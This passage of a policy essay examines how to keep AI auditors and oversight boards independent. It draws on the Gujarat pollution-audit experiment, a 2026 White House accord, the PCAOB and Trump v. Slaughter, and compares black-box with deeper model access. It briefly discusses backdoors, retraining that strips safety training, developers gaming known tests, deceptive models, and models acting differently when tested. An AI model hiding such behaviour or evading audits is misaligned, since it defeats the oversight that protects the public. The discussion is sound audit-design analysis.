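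On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private auditors could examine a developer's management and security and run tests that need only black-box access. An audit oversight board would then oversee only part of the auditing of frontier models. It could oversee almost all the auditing of a tenant-screening tool, because such a tool needs less secrecy and threatens fewer people at once.

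Direct public involvement would need many more staff. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. Experienced evaluators are scarce, so a public body that hired them in its first years would take them from the organisations it needed to do the rest of the audits.

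## The independence of auditors and oversight boards

A competent auditor may still soften its findings if the company it examines can replace it next year. Oversight boards are also vulnerable to pressure from whoever approves their budgets and appoints, and can often dismiss, their members. The best evidence on how to protect auditors' independence comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

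Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

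- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the audit found.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the pollution readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

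The other plants stayed under the old rules, which already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors and reviewed their certificates every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

These safeguards did not work. When the engineers checked a sample of plants under the old rules, they found that auditors had been making up results. For soot and other particles from boilers, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, most of them only just, but the engineers measured 59% over it. Plants also paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the samples.

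Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the new rules, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

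Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while 14% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

#### What the experiment does not prove

The Gujarat experiment, which people often cite as evidence that companies shouldn't pay their own auditors, doesn't isolate the effect of changing who pays. It changed four things at once, and the new fee was also nearly double the old one.

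Duflo and colleagues think the measures depend on one another. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still bribe the one it is assigned, unless someone might repeat the readings. Repeating the readings does little if auditors need a reputation for leniency to be hired again. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the work. They find some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped independently of the other measures, but that evidence doesn't come from the randomised comparison.

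The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on bad results. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities to about one in ten plants. Accurate audits might change AI companies' behavior much less if nobody could impose a comparable penalty.

Repeating some of the auditor's tests is probably the easiest part to copy for AI. A board could rerun a random sample of an auditor's tests on a tenant-screening tool if the company had kept the version the auditor tested. It would be harder to check an auditor's judgement that a frontier developer's monitoring would catch a deceptive agent, because two honest auditors might disagree.

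### Remedies and their costs

Evidence from other industries also suggests that it matters who chooses the auditor. In New York State, drivers choose which station tests their cars' emissions, and the other people who breathe the exhaust have no say. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that stations with more local competitors passed a higher share of cars.

Research on credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The agencies may have differed in other ways, but one would expect this pattern if payment influenced the ratings.

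**A central fund** would collect money from AI companies and pay the auditors. This wouldn't be enough if companies still chose their auditors, since lenient auditors would win more work. Someone would also have to set the fees. Gujarat's researchers could base theirs on the regulator's charges for taking samples, but no such price list exists for auditing a frontier model. If the fee were too low, auditors might skip tests, as they apparently did in Gujarat.

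**Assignment by a regulator** stops companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it can produce poor matches. A random draw might send specialists in hiring software to examine a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Assignment also gives auditors a reason to please the regulator, and an official could send a friendly auditor to a favoured company. Choosing at random among auditors qualified for the job would reduce both problems, but only if there were more than one or two of them.

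**Bans on other services** are meant to stop auditors from going easy on companies that also buy their advice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned accounting firms from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. The evidence from before the ban is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more signs of managing their reported profits. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.

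The case for a ban is simpler when an auditor helped to design the safeguards it is now assessing, because the auditor would be judging its own work. But a ban would lose expertise, because people who know how to break a developer's safeguards are often the best people to help improve them, and a small organisation might have to give up one kind of work to do the other. The rules for a ban would also have to specify whether free use of a developer's models counts as a benefit. METR accepted free use of models for the Hugging Face inquiry but took no payment.

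**Rotation** is meant to stop auditors from becoming too close to the people they examine. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories' working conditions and found that auditors recorded fewer violations when they had visited the factory before. Bribery need not be the cause. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

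American law requires the partner leading a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, but the firm can stay. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, testified in favour of rotating firms as well, but the proposal failed. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation can fail when the next client also wants a lenient auditor. Rotation also means that each new auditor has to learn about the company from the beginning. So few organisations can audit frontier AI that the same two or three might swap clients. Rotating people within an organisation would be more practical.

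An auditor can also depend less on companies by getting its money and information elsewhere. In an online discussion of outside risk assessment, Buck of Redwood Research writes that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with AI developers, so losing those relationships would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. Donors may still put pressure on a group they fund, so the group should disclose who they are.

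Buck also distinguishes reports that set out the facts behind their conclusions from those that rely on private evidence. Readers can check the reasoning in the first kind even if they doubt the auditor's motives. If the auditor reports only that private evidence looked reassuring, readers have to trust the auditor completely. Independence therefore matters most in confidential audits, which are also the kind frontier developers are most likely to want.

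### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 leaves most of these choices to the six companies that signed it. It asks each company for four layers of control, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team must check that this monitoring works, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" must assess it separately. An independent committee of the board of directors then receives the reports and oversees the response.

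The accord originally included no dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December. According to Stan, the companies must also announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards it needs are in place.

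#### Who chooses, and what the auditor checks

Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it, because the published commitments mention no other source of money. The auditor has to assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they are meant to operate. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring software to read one in 100 of its agents' transcripts. If the software does that, the auditor could report that the control works, even if one in 100 is far too few.

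The White House later described the auditor's job more broadly. The companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This could mean examining the models themselves as well as the company's controls, depending on each company's contract with its auditor.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a critical gap in the accord, which doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. The gap is real, although Schellman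 sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who can do them.

#### What happens if a company breaks its promise

The accord states no penalty for breaking its commitments. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

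A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also bring a case if the company misled customers by telling them that an auditor had approved its models. But a company that hired an auditor on weak terms and described the result accurately would probably have kept its promise.

Independent directors on board committees can protect an auditor from a manager who wants to suppress a finding, but they may not be able to resist a controlling shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors.

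Companies could still make these audits more independent than the accord requires. A developer could sign a multi-year contract that it can't cancel over an unfavourable finding, and let the auditor publish the scope of its work and list anything it couldn't examine. These steps wouldn't stop the developer from choosing a lenient auditor, but they would make the choice easier for outsiders to judge.

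#### Europe's audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover the companies' duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks their services pose to the public, and their commitments under codes of conduct.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the law limits their relationship. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If an audit isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must publish the audit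 and its response, although it can remove confidential information.

| | White House accord | Article 37 | Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays | Presumably the company | The company | A central fund |
| Other services | No stated limit | No related services for a year before or after | Not tested |
| Longest run with one client | No stated limit | Ten years | Three years |
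| Standard | The company's own controls | The Act and codes of conduct | Legal pollution limits |
| Routine repeat of the auditor's tests | No | No | Yes, for 20% of readings |
| Penalty for the company | None stated | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act | Fines, closure or loss of utilities |

Article 37 addresses most of Desai's questions about conflicts of interest and gives the public audit reports to read. But like the old system in Gujarat, it sets rules for auditors while leaving companies free to choose a lenient one. The European Commission can investigate platforms directly, which may discourage the worst reports, but it can't tell how often audits are too favourable without repeating a random sample of the auditors' tests.

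### Who appoints and funds the board

A regulator or oversight board could assign auditors and repeat their tests, but then the auditors' independence would depend on the board's. The independence of the American accounting board, the PCAOB, for example, is only partly protected.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is funded by fees on listed companies, investment companies, broker-dealers and accounting firms, according to the CFA Institute's *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025). It receives no money directly from Congress, so legislators can't cut its funding through the annual spending bills. An audited company also can't withhold its fee because it dislikes an inspection.

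But the SEC approves the board's budget and appoints its five members. Robert Pawlewicz, an accounting professor, told the trade publication CFO Dive that an administration could make the board ineffective without destroying it, and suggested watching its next budget for signs of this. The board had roughly $400 million in 2025, according to The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that it has $350 million for 2027. This cut of about an eighth shows that fees alone don't protect a budget, though it doesn't prove sabotage, since a board can become more efficient.

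#### The attempt to abolish the accounting board

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a large tax and spending bill that would also have closed the board. The bill gave the SEC a year to take over the board's work, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The SEC's chairman said the agency would seek additional money to do this. It had asked for $100 million, a quarter of what the board was spending.

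Republicans were using a procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that June that abolishing the board didn't qualify. The proposal would therefore have needed 60 votes (Flook, 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*), and the Senate dropped it. Because the obstacle was procedural, a later Congress could try again with a separate bill.

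The board has since changed direction under new leadership. In June 2026 it proposed withdrawing a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it voted to relax the quality control standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). It also planned to close the office that represents investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

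The people who appoint a board's members can change what it does without abolishing it. Supporters might describe such changes as relief from costly rules, while critics might say the board is giving in to the firms it supervises.

#### Expertise and capture

A board needs members who understand the work they supervise, and most people who do have worked in the industry. Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. It can happen without corruption, because former colleagues tend to share ideas about which rules are reasonable.

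The Sarbanes-Oxley Act reserves two of the accounting board's five seats for current or former certified public accountants and bars them from the other three. EU law is stricter. The people who govern national audit oversight bodies must have gone at least three years without carrying out a statutory audit.

Rules for board members don't stop conflicts of interest among staff. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some came from former board employees who had joined the firm, and some from a board employee who hoped for a job there. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

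An AI board would have a harder time finding experts without conflicts of interest, since few people outside the companies evaluate frontier models. If it excluded everyone who had recently worked for a developer or an evaluator, it might not understand the audits it inspected. A reasonable compromise would be to give such people a minority of the seats, require them to sell any shares in AI companies and make them wait before returning to the industry. Some good candidates would refuse those terms, especially those with shares worth millions of dollars.

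### Who can dismiss the board

A fixed term offers little protection if someone can end it early. Until 2010 the SEC could remove a member of the accounting board only for good cause, such as serious misconduct. People generally understood that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause as well.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), a campaign group and an accounting firm that the board had inspected challenged this arrangement. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that two layers of protection from dismissal left the president with too little control over people who exercised executive power. The Court removed the board members' protection but let the board continue. The SEC can now dismiss board members at will, and in 2021 it dismissed the chairman, William Duhnke.

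The Supreme Court weakened the other layer on 29 June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't limit the president's power to remove FTC members. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

The ruling affects the 2021 proposal for AI audits because Deborah Raji saw the FTC as a good candidate to arrange auditors' access. The FTC's five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). But a president can now dismiss a commissioner who supports an audit of a politically favoured company.

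The effects on other agencies are less certain. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. If the SEC is one of them, a president who wants to change the accounting board can dismiss commissioners until the rest agree to replace its members. The Court didn't decide whether a president can directly remove officials appointed by the head of an agency, such as the accounting board's members.

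#### Whether Congress could protect an AI board

A new AI board probably couldn't have the protection that the FTC has lost. The Court treated issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing in federal court as executive powers. A board that set legally binding standards for auditors and punished those who broke them would exercise at least some of these powers. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a board created in 2027 would lack.

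Congress could leave the work to a private accreditation body, which would choose its own leaders but couldn't fine anyone or compel a developer to cooperate. It would probably also depend on fees from the auditors it accredited. Calling a government board private wouldn't avoid the problem. The accounting board is legally a non-profit corporation, yet the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes.

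The Congressional Research Service describes other ways to limit a president's influence. Congress could require the Senate to confirm members, and it could require a quorum or a supermajority for the board's decisions. If a five-member board needed four votes to withdraw an auditor's certificate, three members from the president's party couldn't do it alone. But a president who wanted less oversight could dismiss the other two, leaving the board unable to withdraw any certificates.

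### The case for political control

Protecting an oversight board from politicians also makes it less accountable to voters. A board overseeing AI audits could decide which auditors may work and what they must test, and so influence which products reach the market. If the board made bad decisions, the public would have no direct way to replace its members. If the industry had captured the board, the protection would preserve the industry's influence.

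The Supreme Court's majority reasoned similarly, holding that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected president, who must be able to remove the people exercising it. Slaughter's side argued that Congress had relied on the older decision when it created agencies insulated from the president. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* explains that the Court saw this reliance as part of the problem, because Congress can't give itself more power than the Constitution allows.

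The three dissenting justices replied that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Slaughter told NPR before the ruling that preserving the FTC's independence was vital. The dissenters and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, both suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them.

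The democratic argument is stronger for general policy than for individual cases. Elected officials should decide how much risk from AI the public has to accept and how much companies should spend on reducing it. But voters gain nothing when a president can save a particular auditor from discipline or assign a lenient one to a political ally.

Congress can give an AI board some independence without protecting its members' jobs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies use their powers. A law could require the board to assign auditors by lottery, repeat a fixed share of their tests and publish its reasons for every disciplinary decision. A president could still replace the board's members, but the new members would have to follow the same rules until Congress changed them.

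## How much access an auditor needs

An independent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company shows it too little. An auditor might ask for any of seven kinds of evidence, but none of them answers every question.

| Evidence | What it can help to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How the system treats the cases the auditor tries | Why, and what happens in cases nobody tried |
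| Model internals | What information the model holds and what most affects its results | Whether real people suffered, and what the company knew |
| Training data | Where a bias or a dangerous ability may have come from | Whether the model learned it |
| Usage records | What happened to real people, and how often | The cause |
| Internal test results | What the company checked and found | Whether its tests were sound |
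| Documents | What the company planned and promised | Whether it kept to the plan |
| Staff | Why they made particular choices | Whether their accounts are complete |

Some evidence is useless to an auditor without the rest. Raji and colleagues recount that Facebook gave social scientists incomplete data without clearly explaining what it meant, so they could not interpret it. They also cite research finding that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

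### A hiring audit, level by level

A hypothetical hiring model scores applications from 0 to 100 and passes everyone who scores at least 70. The employer sees only who passed. An auditor wants to know whether the model disadvantages women.

An auditor with black-box access can submit made-up applications and see which ones pass. For example, it could submit 2,000 applications twice each, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. If 40% of the men's versions pass and 39% of the women's do, the name makes little difference.

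But real applicants differ in more than their names. The company's usage records show that 30% of men passed last year and only 21% of women. Under the four-fifths rule, a common American test, a model fails if any group's pass rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Women's pass rate was 70% of men's, so the model fails. The auditor needs plenty of records to be sure of this. The nine-point gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points with 100 applicants of each sex, but only about one point with 10,000 of each.

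The auditor can't tell from the records why the gap exists. Perhaps fewer of the women had relevant experience, or perhaps the model penalises something that is more common among women. Grey-box access, a limited view of the model's workings, could include the exact score behind each decision. The auditor can then change one detail at a time and see effects too small to turn a pass into a fail. In this case, the auditor finds that a one-year career break lowers an applicant's score by six points.

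The auditor found this only because it thought of testing career breaks. With white-box access, it can calculate how much a small change to each part of an application would alter the score. This may reveal penalties it did not think to test for, such as one for a phrase that part-time workers often use.

An auditor can train a simple program to guess applicants' sex from the model's internal calculations. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't using applicants' sex. If the program succeeds, the auditor still has to show that this information affects the score.

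The training data might show that the model learned from old performance reviews in which managers had marked down people who took leave. Internal test results might show that the developer knew about the penalty for career breaks before release, and staff could explain why they kept it. To find out whether people with career breaks do the job any worse, though, an auditor would also need records of how well the people hired went on to perform.

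### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a model's outputs. A language model accepts so many inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Researchers designed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose internals were secret, using the internals of an openly available model.

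Black-box auditors also can't study a model separately from the filters around it, so they can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked a harmful answer. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Retraining a model on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety training, and an auditor can test for this only if it is allowed to retrain the model.

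Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, but notes that it works for any kind of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. The results reflect practice only if the company treats the auditor like any other user. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during inspection periods. An AI auditor should therefore make some of its queries look like ordinary use.

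#### Testing the argument

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what each kind of access adds to an audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied how much of a model the auditors could see, how many queries they could make and how large the networks were.

In the first, the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small models with biases of different sizes, so they knew the right answers. For all but the smallest auditing networks, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. More access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference in the model's outputs.

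The second task was to catch a developer that cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection, which is no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw scores and all its internal layers raised the detection score by about 0.19 on average.

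In the third task, the auditors had to detect lies by four large language models. They scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the models' internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that view. But auditors with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. For some of these lies, more access made the results worse, possibly because the auditors had learned the quirks of their training examples.

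These results support Casper and colleagues' position on manipulation and deception, and Google's on simple measures of fairness. They are inconclusive because the first two tasks used tiny models and none of the three involved backdoors or dangerous abilities. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

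For the hypothetical hiring audit, the findings suggest starting with many queries and records. The auditor would have a stronger claim to see the system's internals if it suspected the company of faking its answers or needed to explain a gap it had already found.

### Access without a copy

NIST's face recognition tests are the best-known example of mediated access. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) reports that NIST runs the companies' software itself, although Raji and colleagues describe the companies as running their own models for NIST. Each company sends NIST a compiled library, which computers can run but people can't easily read.

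NIST's program passes a photo to the company's software library, which converts it into a "template", a block of data in a format the company keeps secret. The program later passes two templates to the library, which returns a score for how similar the faces are. NIST knows which photos show the same person, so it can calculate how often the software is wrong, including for particular groups.

Companies and NIST can therefore keep their source code and test photos secret, respectively. In a related programme on disguised faces, NIST uses photos that only it can access, according to AFCEA's *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers*. This stops companies from tuning their software to the test.

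The disadvantage is that NIST learns how often the software fails but not why. The companies also choose when to submit software, and the tests cover prototypes as well as products on sale, according to Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing face recognition vendor test*. A police department therefore can't assume it has bought the version NIST tested. Access alone also didn't lead NIST to measure differences between demographic groups, which it did only after Gender Shades.

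The method suits face recognition because every product does the same job. Designing one interface for hiring tools would be harder, since some score written applications while others score videos or games.

**Secure rooms** let an auditor examine a model on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The model never leaves the building, and the auditor can explore it more freely than through a fixed interface. But the auditor must travel, may not be able to bring its own tools, and works where the company can watch.

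**Remote queries** let an auditor send tests to the company's servers, which run them on the model and return the results. In the most flexible version, the auditor could use every white-box technique that Casper and colleagues list except copying the weights. It could develop its tests on a mock model before sending them to the real one. Remote queries protect the weights, but the company can see what the auditor is testing. Overly detailed results might also allow someone to reconstruct parts of the model. In 2024, Casper and colleagues considered designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface an open problem.

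**Privacy-preserving methods** further restrict what the auditor sees. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs an agreed calculation and releases only the result. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove mathematically that a particular model produced a result, without revealing the model. These methods could protect applicants' records as well as trade secrets.

However, the auditor has to decide in advance what to calculate, and can't look through the records if the answer seems odd. With a zero-knowledge proof, someone must also check that customers are using the model the proof covers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that these tools probably need to become more efficient before they can work reliably at scale. Secure enclaves require everyone involved to be online at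 the same time.

### The case for compulsory access

Forcing companies to give auditors access makes sense if testing from the outside misses important faults, companies won't volunteer enough access, and they can provide it without exposing secrets or personal data. Each of these claims can be challenged.

#### What outsiders can find without help

Gender Shades and ProPublica's study of court risk scores both found serious problems without privileged access. Outsiders can test some hiring tools too. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) sets out a way to check, without involving the vendor, whether a tool's personality scores are stable, which they must be to be valid. Given such examples, companies might reasonably ask why anyone needs a legal right to more access.

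A tool can be stable and still be wrong, so a test of stability can show that a tool is bad but not that it is good. Outsiders also can't see what happened to real applicants. In the hypothetical hiring audit, the test with made-up names found almost nothing, and the gap appeared only in the company's records.

The finding that a model's internals add little to fairness audits therefore doesn't remove the need for compulsory access. For a hiring or tenant-screening tool, a legal right to see past decisions and send thousands of queries would probably help auditors more than a right to inspect the model.

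#### What companies volunteer

The audit of HireVue shows that access a company gives voluntarily is hard to judge. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the auditor, ORCAA, relied on documents about one assessment and conversations with staff and outsiders, and did not test HireVue's data or models itself.

HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that the company "did not limit the information ORCAA had access to in any way", according to HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022). She added that HireVue's team had provided every analysis the auditors requested.

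Both accounts could be true. But when a company runs the analysis, the auditor has to trust it to choose the right applicants and report the results accurately. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) acknowledges that the auditors accepted HireVue's assurances about its progress on planned fixes without checking them.

The audit prompted an analysis that found a problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of video answers for people to score, and it did this more often for some ethnic groups. Very short answers were a key cause, so HireVue began having the algorithm score them. An auditor can therefore raise a good question from documents and conversations alone.

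An audit of one use case gives much weaker support for a general claim that a product is fair than for a claim about that case. ORCAA cautioned that the case it studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. HireVue nevertheless described the assessment as "representative" when it announced the results in *Industry leadership*. An auditor with data from many of HireVue's assessments could have checked whether it was.

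Other companies have volunteered far more. Pymetrics gave researchers at Northeastern University its documents, data and source code. Over three months in 2020, they examined seven models, some chosen at random from recent clients' models. Raji and colleagues object that Pymetrics helped frame the questions, although Brookings reports that the auditors didn't tell the company what the examination would involve. OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, though it limited what they could study. Perhaps customers and public pressure will lead more companies to give outsiders access.

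A company with a serious fault to hide has the least reason to follow these examples. Most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access when Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field.

Companies can also restrict an audit by allowing too little time. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations of models. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, evaluators can find obvious problems but usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. A legal minimum for evaluation time would help.

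#### Secrets and personal data

Even limited access can reveal secrets. Many models can output the probability of each possible next word, and researchers have used these probabilities to infer parts of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk, because developers regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors. Auditors can sign confidentiality agreements, as employees do, and lose their right to work if they break them. This is a fair point about the size of the risk, but auditors still add to the risk that employees already pose.

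Privacy is a particular problem for audits of discrimination, because the auditor needs to know applicants' sex, race or other sensitive characteristics. The company's servers could calculate the pass rates and release only the totals, leaving out groups so small that a person might be identified. But this would hide discrimination against those groups. In other cases the information doesn't exist. ORCAA notes that employers often don't ask applicants about disability or religion, so a right to see HireVue's records would not have revealed how its software treated these groups.

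Controlled access can make a company's exposure small, but not necessarily zero. Whether the remaining exposure is acceptable depends on what could leak.

### Matching access to the risk

An audit of a frontier model should avoid giving anyone a new way to copy the weights. Auditors can instead query the model remotely or examine it in a secure room. Each person who can copy the weights is someone a thief could bribe, threaten or hack, and a thief who obtained them could run the model without safeguards and use it to attack other people. The theft of a hiring model's weights, by contrast, would mainly hurt the company that made it.

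Giving evaluators access carries risks even when the weights are protected. Evaluators sometimes test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could ask this version for help with a cyberattack. An evaluator's notes on how to get past a safety filter would also be valuable to criminals. Companies can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, logs of what each evaluator does, and rules that limit evaluators to the access they need for their task.

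Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for tests of dangerous abilities.

| Level | Access to the model | Other information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Grey-box, including some retraining | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | A significant jump in abilities |
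| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the deeper tests. This could keep the most dangerous material among fewer organisations, but those organisations would become more attractive targets.

Fixed levels require someone to judge how dangerous a model is before deciding how closely to examine it. If the developer makes that judgement, a model with undetected abilities could get the lightest audit. An auditor could instead start with black-box access and the developer's internal test results, and gain the right to see more if it found a warning sign. Such signs might include audit results that conflict with the developer's, or evidence that the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

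Companies and auditors could also bargain over what the company provides. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to open its model's internals could offer more data or computing power instead. That would work well for the hiring audit, where thousands of extra records would be more useful than the weights. But it would be a bad trade if the auditor suspected the company of faking its answers, because in the experiment no number of yes-or-no answers exposed the cheating.

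## Laws and bills that would compel access

Neither American nor EU law yet gives certified auditors the right to demand access to an AI system unless the company has hired them. In 2021, Deborah Raji proposed giving that right to auditors the company hasn't hired. Several laws and bills provide for access by other people, and they differ most in who qualifies.

| Who gets in | Existing law | Proposals |
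|---|---|---|
| Government staff | EU AI Act | SAFE AI Act |
| Experts the government appoints | EU AI Act | Auditors working for the Federal Trade Commission |
| Vetted researchers | Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Platform Accountability and Transparency Act |
| Auditors the company hires | Illinois, from 2028; EU rules for large platforms and some biometric systems | FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act |
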